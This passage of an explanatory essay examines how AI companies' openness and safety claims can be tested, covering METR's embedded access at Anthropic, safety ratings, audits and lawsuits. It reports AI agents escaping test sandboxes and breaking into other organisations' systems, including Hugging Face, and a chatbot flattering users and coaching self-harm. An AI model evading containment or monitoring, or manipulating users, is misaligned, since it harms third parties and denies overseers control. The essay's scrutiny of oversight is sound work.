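A better reply is that warnings can hurt the company that issues them, because they give governments a reason to intervene. Axios reports that after the White House raised a security vulnerability in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic disputed its seriousness, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Warnings could also be used against a company in court. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would be negligent if its open model enabled a large attack, but one that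 had publicly predicted such attacks would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen them.

Warnings about AI's dangers may also add to public distrust. Gioino contrasts Amodei's warnings with airline advertising, which by the 1930s avoided mountains, night flights and even maintenance work in case they made people think of crashes. She cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. Amodei blames such attitudes on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. The survey doesn't show who is right, because people could distrust AI for either reason or for many others.

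These drawbacks weaken the charge that the warnings are just advertising, but they don't refute it, because the whole industry shares the distrust while the company with the best reputation for safety gets most of the reassured customers. The subject of the warning also matters, because saying that AI in general could be catastrophic one day hurts a company much less than admitting that the model it sells today has a serious fault.

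Many people inside these companies do seem worried. Willison records that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. Most of them presumably don't work in marketing, which makes a coordinated lie less likely, though they could be sincere and still be wrong.

### What else would the company do?

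Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can ask what else it would do if its stated reason were the true one. A company that withholds weights because of danger would:

- name the danger and publish evidence of it;
- release models that don't have the dangerous ability;
- limit what its own paying customers can do with the model, where they could cause the same harm;
- give trusted researchers and defenders some access;
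- describe the training data and anything else that is safe to publish;
- say what would lead it to release the weights.

OpenAI did most of this with GPT-2. Anthropic's record is mixed. It supports compulsory tests for both closed and open models, and The Next Web reports that its Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its hacking models so they can find and fix flaws. But according to Techdirt, Anthropic had not released the weights of any model by July 2026. Releasing an old Claude model weaker than Kimi K3 would add little to what people can already do, and Anthropic itself calls harmless open models a public good. Danger therefore can't explain why it kept every model closed, although its business interests could. Anthropic doesn't claim in its statement that danger is the only reason, but the evidence doesn't support defending the whole policy on safety grounds.

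Meta does better on releasing weaker models, since it published Muse Spark Open while keeping Muse Wonder closed. But it is less consistent, because it has warned against letting a few companies control AI while keeping control of its own best model.

The danger can be real even if a company fails this test. If a company withheld a model that could help people make weapons, the public would be safer even if the company's only motive was to protect its profits. The test shows only how much credit the company deserves for its stated reason.

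It also works for a company that releases weights. Meta says that open releases help advance safety work across the field. If that is an important reason for releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta should publish tests of versions with the safeguards removed, and tell researchers enough about the training data to investigate where the dangerous abilities came from.

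## What can outside evaluators establish about a safety claim?

Published test results help only if readers can trust them, and developers have reasons to present their own results favorably. Outside evaluators have fewer reasons to do so, but they usually see much less. They can judge what a company discloses and promises from its public documents, and they can test how a released model behaves. To learn whether the company did what it said it did, they generally have to see internal records and talk to staff.

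### Ratings from public documents

Several groups grade AI companies on what they publish, much as the openness indices grade models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly study hosted by Stanford University, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM ranked first.

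The fall in the average is hard to interpret because in 2025 the researchers revised their criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, both for the first time. Adding low-scoring companies can lower an average by itself. If ten companies average 50 and three newcomers get 15 each, the new average is 545 ÷ 13, or about 42, even though no company has become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31. Newcomers can't explain that drop, but harder criteria might explain part of it.

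The scores may also reflect how willing companies were to take part. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, scores the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 judgements, so a company that thinks its mark is unfair can identify exactly which ones it disputes. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power is demanding, but it is reasonable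 when the companies say their products could cause a catastrophe.

The broadest of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
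|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which concerns catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. So they are fairly open about preparations that the reviewers consider poor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause.

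None of these ratings can establish that a company does what its documents describe. If two companies publish the same framework, they will get the same mark for it, even if one runs every test in it and the other skips half. A third company that tests more carefully than either but publishes nothing will get a worse mark. A rating of a framework also applies only to the version the raters read, and companies often change these documents without saying what they changed. A company's grade doesn't show how its models behave, either. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

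### Tests of a released model

Anyone with access to a model can test it without relying on the developer's documents. Such tests are very good at refuting strong claims. If a company says its model never helps with fraud, a tester can disprove this by getting the model to write one fraudulent letter. *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. A company that advertises its model as impossible to misuse is therefore overstating the model's safety.

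Tests are much worse at confirming that a model is safe than at showing that it is unsafe. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for help with a crime in 300 different ways, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate were 1 per cent, the evaluator would still see 300 refusals about one time in twenty, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. So the result is only moderately good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the rate were just under 1 per cent and 100,000 people made similar requests, the model would give almost a thousand harmful answers. The result also counts as evidence only if the evaluator's requests resemble those of real criminals, who may be more persistent or inventive, and if the model doesn't recognise the test.

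An outside evaluator also sees only the finished product. If it refuses a request, the evaluator may not know whether the model was trained to refuse or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters little to a customer of a hosted service, but it matters a great deal if the company later releases the weights without the filter.

### What an auditor would need to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out what a third-party audit of an AI company's safety and security could involve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors more confident in their conclusions at higher levels. The two lowest differ in these ways:

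| | Limited assurance (AAL-1) | Moderate assurance (AAL-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | At least months |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's practices more broadly |
| Access to models | Several versions and settings, through an API | A partial view of the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, and the ability to remove every safeguard |
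| Access to the company | A limited amount of private information about the system and related decisions | Safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, some of the training data, and interviews with staff |

At the moderate level, auditors would also see records of how the company allocates its computing power, which could have settled whether OpenAI kept its promise to its Superalignment team. Auditors who can remove safeguards could find out what a model such as Muse Spark Open does without them. Access to some of the training data would let them check whether a company filtered out weapons research as it claimed. Auditors would probably learn none of this from a limited audit, which lasts a few weeks and covers one system. A company that advertises an "independent audit" should therefore say what the auditors saw.

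Some of this access already exists. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). It could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes they produce before answering. METR stated that, apart from any redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

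### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under these terms. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

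EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools. They also have company equipment and workspace. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

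Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms are stricter than those METR had been working under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, came out five days after the announcement but under an older agreement. That agreement let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The review was light and based only on an internal version of Anthropic's own report.

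Anthropic redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which investigated how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

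That right is much broader than the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. The dates may explain the difference, since Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives 12 August as the day METR began work at Anthropic. But the new terms might not have prevented the redactions, which Anthropic said removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If one of the preset categories covers such information, Anthropic could redact as much from METR's next report.

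The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in late November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, and a company that fears faster AI development has a reason beyond profit not to help its rivals speed up. But it could keep the evidence from rivals and still let a second evaluator read it, under the same confidentiality terms as METR, and report whether it supports METR's conclusions.

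### What METR found with this access

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was quite unsure, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. In a letter, White broadly accepted the conclusions.

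The range was therefore still wide after eleven weeks of access. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. More access would be of limited help because the company itself can't answer the question.

Access made more of a difference on a narrower question, which was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading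 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was true according to its central estimate, but readers would be unlikely to guess from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible. Whatever Anthropic intended, this is a small example of safety washing by half-truth, and nobody could have found it from the public report alone.

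METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed. A specific disagreement like this is about the most useful thing an outside evaluator can produce, because the company now has to answer it.

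### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic writes that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets the financial condition because it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large numbers of free tokens from these companies to run their models.

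In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent because it accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens, the main thing AI companies sell. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

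The staffing objection is hard to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work on the acceleration study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. That is enough to investigate one question well, but not to monitor a company that trains and releases models all year. Even six full-time evaluators would have to choose carefully what to look at.

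METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. In May 2026, it concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). In November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. But a friendly evaluator could criticise a survey and still hesitate to publish a finding that would stop a product launch, and METR has not yet had to publish one.

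SE Gyges's strongest point is about power. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. The comparison is fair about access, but a bank can't remove its supervisors for writing an unwelcome report, and METR, unlike bank supervisors, can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR is more like a journalist with unusually good access to the company. Still, SE Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a malicious lie, because Amodei openly presented the step as a voluntary commitment.

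Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture gives the evaluator less financial independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. If Accenture is too critical, it could lose both a client and good terms with a supplier. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow established standards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

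### What would show that the arrangement works?

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow release decisions, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Outsiders could see results from each of these. For example, METR might report a broken commitment before Anthropic mentions it, or describe a launch that Anthropic delayed because its safeguards weren't ready. A delay like that would be good evidence that Anthropic is keeping Amodei's promise in November to take as long as necessary over safety.

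The best evidence would come from how Anthropic treats METR after a serious disagreement. If METR published a finding that cost Anthropic money, and METR's staff still had their laptops and access six months later, SE Gyges's objection about power would look much weaker. Readers should also expect redactions to stay within the announced categories, and expect METR to say so when it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

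A year without bad news would show very little, because Anthropic might have behaved well or six people might have missed something. Repeating the work would help distinguish between these explanations. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu use "audit-washing" for audits that lack clear standards and so give false assurance. Even a careful and accurate audit can give false assurance if it covers only one narrow question and the company lets the public believe it covered everything.

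A company can use a rating for safety washing by quoting its rank without its grade. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it came first in the AI Safety Index, and customers would probably not guess that its grade was a C+. A company can also mislead people by saying something like "outside experts tested our model before release", which could mean that the experts had a month with every safeguard removed or an afternoon with the public version.

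Inside access could create the most false assurance because it sounds the most thorough. METR once had to correct the impression that it was an auditor, saying it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. Its access has improved greatly since then, but the acceleration study answered a single question about Anthropic, and only METR and Anthropic can see most of the best evidence for the answer.

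So far the METR arrangement isn't audit-washing, since METR has published its uncertainty and disclosed the redactions, and Anthropic admits that outsiders can't easily verify the work. The Accenture partnership is at greater risk of becoming audit-washing because it has a paying client and no agreed standards, although Anthropic has been candid about both problems. Either arrangement would become audit-washing if Anthropic began telling customers that independent auditors had found its models safe. METR found only that the catastrophic risk from one set of models, in one area, was low in mid-July.

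## When is a misleading claim of openness or safety unlawful?

Courts and regulators can punish a company for a misleading claim of openness or safety only if someone shows that the claim broke a rule, such as a law on advertising, a duty to disclose information or a ban on misleading investors. Openness washing and safety washing are not offences in their own right, and some fairly clear cases break none of these rules.

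### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act imposes four basic duties on developers that offer a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) in Europe. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
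- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers don't have to do the first two if they release the model under a free and open source licence. To qualify, they must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

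The duties on copyright and training content apply to open models too because, according to the Act's preamble, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. Critics of "open" models make much the same complaint.

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each text fragment in the training data. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ and lose the exemption.

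Developers above the threshold must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open licence does not make a dangerous model less dangerous, and according to the preamble, a developer may find it harder to take the necessary measures after an open release. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the most advanced models are above the threshold. The legal benefits of openness therefore go mainly to developers of small and medium-sized models.

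The European Commission published guidelines in 2025 on which licences qualify. They rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, limit the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify because of its limit of 700 million users, and Muse Spark Open's doesn't because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about limits meant to prevent harm, and accepts some narrow restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

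A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. It can sell optional support or hosting, but not a service that users need to make the model work. Nor can it offer the model only through a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally counts as charging too.

The exemption gives developers a reason to call a model open source, but the label doesn't determine whether they qualify. A company can qualify without using the term, and it can't qualify if its licence excludes large competitors, whatever it calls the model. A company that wrongly relies on the exemption has failed to keep documents it owed the regulator, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

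This test has two weaknesses. Nobody approves the exemption in advance, so a company can wrongly rely on it until the Commission asks for the documents. And losing the exemption doesn't stop a company from describing its model as open source in a press release. Somebody has to use advertising law to stop that.

In 2022 an American appeals court upheld an order that stopped PureThink from advertising a database as a "free and open source" version of a rival's product. The rival, Neo4j, had added a clause to its licence that forbade people to sell the software. The makers of the version PureThink promoted had deleted that clause without the right to do so, which meant customers were relying on a permission they did not have.

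The court treated "open source" as a factual claim that can be false, but the deleted clause made that case unusually easy. A competitor that sued Meta over the term would have to show that customers were misled and that it lost business as a result. Meta would reply that the industry has not agreed on what "open source" means for AI.

### When a safety claim counts as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, considers a claim deceptive if it meets three conditions. The company must have made a representation or left out information. The representation or omission must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decisions, such as whether to buy the product.

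The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that advertises a safety feature and tests it only afterwards has broken the rule, even if the feature turns out to work.

Companies remain free to praise themselves in general terms, which lawyers call puffery. Here is how the conditions might apply to two invented sentences from an AI company's website:

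| | "We test our agents only on computers with no internet connection." | "We put safety at the heart of everything we do." |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a factual claim? | Yes. The company's records would confirm or refute it. | Hardly. It is difficult to imagine a record that would refute it. |
| Could it mislead a reasonable customer? | Yes, if some of the computers were online. | Probably not, because customers expect companies to talk like this. |
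| Is it material? | Probably, for a hospital about to let the agents into its network. Less clearly for someone who wants recipes. | It would be hard to show that anyone bought the product because of it. |

Whether a misleading claim is unlawful can depend on where it appears and who it is addressed to. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of "sandboxed", which means that a program runs in a sealed-off environment. The word may be harmless embellishment in a blog post but a testable claim in a sales presentation to a business. In 2026 Anthropic told its Claude models during a test that they had no internet access, when they did, and the models used it to break into other organisations' systems. Brinsa notes that a prompt to a model is not advertising, even if it is false.

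The FTC has applied these rules to an AI company's claims about its own product. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence to support it. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without competent testing. The FTC would have found it much harder to challenge a vague claim, such as that the company "cared deeply about fairness".

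Consumer law is poorly suited to washing aimed at anyone other than customers. If OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team misled anybody, it was probably researchers deciding where to work and legislators deciding how much to trust the company. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocates its computing power. A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a statement about the present, because a company can sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind.

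### The states' suits against OpenAI

Each American state has consumer protection laws that its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can enforce in court. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land reports that the complaint has ten counts and that the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

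On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), each state claims that ChatGPT has hurt young users and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The states say OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable and seem compassionate, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and restrictions on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves.

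OpenAI disputes this account. It told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that the teen version has safeguards against content such as self-harm and violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In a longer statement in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI calls these protections "industry-leading" but adds that "no system can be perfect". It also says it wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

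The states accuse OpenAI of both harm and deception, which need different evidence. If a teenager received a ChatGPT response that described a dangerous mixture of drugs as safe, that is evidence of harm. To prove deception, a state must also show that OpenAI told families something that led them to expect better. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, says that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe". A court will want to know what the company wrote, where parents would have seen it and whether it mentioned the limits. The word "safe" is close to puffery unless the company is more specific, for example by writing "safe for teenagers" next to a list of parental controls.

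OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect is a reasonable answer to a charge that it failed to prevent every harm, but a weaker answer to a charge of deception, unless OpenAI told parents this just as plainly before they let their children use the product.

The states also allege a public nuisance, meaning that the company endangered public health. They could win on nuisance without proving that anyone was misled, so a victory wouldn't necessarily establish safety washing.

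### California and the break-in at Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit on 16 November that is more directly about safety washing. It concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. He alleges that it actually ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

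These allegations fit the legal conditions unusually well. Whether a company watched its tests is a factual question that its own logs should help settle. It is harder to judge how much the assurances promised. A company that says it monitors its tests hasn't promised to catch every escape. But if Bonta can show that nobody was watching for days at a time, or that OpenAI ignored its own rules, the assurances will look misleading even if they are read as promising little.

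OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. That may be a fair objection to Bonta's choice of defendant, but it doesn't address what OpenAI told the public. If every lab has lost control of its agents, a company that advertises tight control has even more reason to word that claim carefully.

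### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Its spokesperson declined to say more, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to the Associated Press (*FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, says the agency is looking at allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and could formally demand information. The agency also plans to ask METR for information.

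It isn't clear whether the FTC is interested in safety claims. Brinsa points out that the agency hasn't named the products or said whether it is building a case about deception, unfairness or both. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. An unfairness case could therefore succeed against a company that made no claims about safety.

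For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, which is a lighter penalty than the headlines suggest. It can seek fines if the company breaks the order. The FTC's inquiry may matter more than the penalty, because the agency can compel companies to hand over internal records that critics of safety claims normally lack.

### California's frontier AI law and the EU's code

General consumer law covers only the safety claims a company chooses to make, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

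The act also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages this risk, or whether it follows its framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

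The EU addresses similar issues in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act.

| | California's act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
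| Who reads the framework | The public, apart from redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if this helps to deal with the risks |
| When the framework changes | The developer publishes it with a justification within 30 days | The developer sends the update to the AI Office |
| Misleading statements | Unlawful if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
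| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None under the code itself; 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |

California's act protects the public from misleading statements more directly than EU law does, because a company can breach it by publishing a misleading blog post. The EU can impose much larger fines, but mostly for what a developer does and what it tells regulators.

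Neither requires a developer to list each change to its framework, so many revisions can still go unannounced. Zhu gives the example of Anthropic, which has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the changes between four versions of the compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the description. Anthropic wrote the compliance framework for California's law, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the scaling policy, although a false statement about that promise could still be unlawful.

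The act's penalties are small for companies of this size. The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI instead cites California's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. A claim that misled a million Californians could in theory bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion under that law, but might count as a single $1 million violation of the newer act.

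Congress could still replace state rules like California's with a national law. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill had not passed by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Misleading investors about AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has punished companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. It announced its first such settlements in March 2024, with two investment advisers that paid a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had said it used its clients' data to help its AI predict which companies would succeed. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done this, but it went on making similar claims until 2023. The dated admission made it easy to prove washing in the sense of keeping a claim after learning that it is false.

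In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's finances and cooperation.

These cases are a useful precedent for safety claims because the SEC treated statements about how an AI system works as facts that investors rely on. "People monitor every test" is the same sort of claim as "nobody has to take the orders". Investors may also care about things that ordinary customers ignore. Someone who just wants recipes has no interest in whether Anthropic follows its framework, but a shareholder might, since a disaster or a large fine would reduce the value of the shares.

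But courts often reject investors' complaints about lofty language. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had praised its integrity and said it had policies for complying with the law, before regulators found serious failures. An appeals court dismissed the claims because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. Dario Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, made as Anthropic's shares began trading, is somewhat more definite, but an investor would probably still have to show that he didn't mean it or knew of facts that contradicted it.

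### Does liability teach companies to say less?

A company can avoid legal trouble by making vaguer claims. IntelliVision got into trouble for claiming "zero" bias, while Cigna escaped because its statements were so vague. A lawyer who reads both cases will tell an AI company to delete the sentence about isolated computers and keep the one about putting safety at the heart of everything, which would leave the public knowing less than before.

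Frank statements can also be used against a company. Altman told Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Bird quoted this remark when she announced Iowa's suit. The remark is the opposite of safety washing, and other executives may conclude that they should keep such views to themselves. Companies may also hesitate to give METR access to their records if the FTC can ask METR for its findings.

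This objection is stronger for some statements than for others. Customers lose only false comfort if a company stops advertising isolated tests because it can't prove they were isolated, but outsiders lose some of the best evidence they have if it stops publishing its failed tests and security incidents. Legislators can punish unsupported advertising while requiring companies to report bad news. California's law does some of this, since developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. Its exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith also protects a company that honestly reports a test result and later finds a mistake.

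The law gives companies a new reason to weaken their safety frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. A developer that promises to pause training at a certain level of danger risks a fine if it continues, so it has an incentive to promise only to "consider appropriate measures", which is hard to break. The EU's code handles this better because signatories must define in advance which risks they will accept and what they will do if a model exceeds them. But they submit the full details to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

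## How can a reader test a claim of openness or safety?

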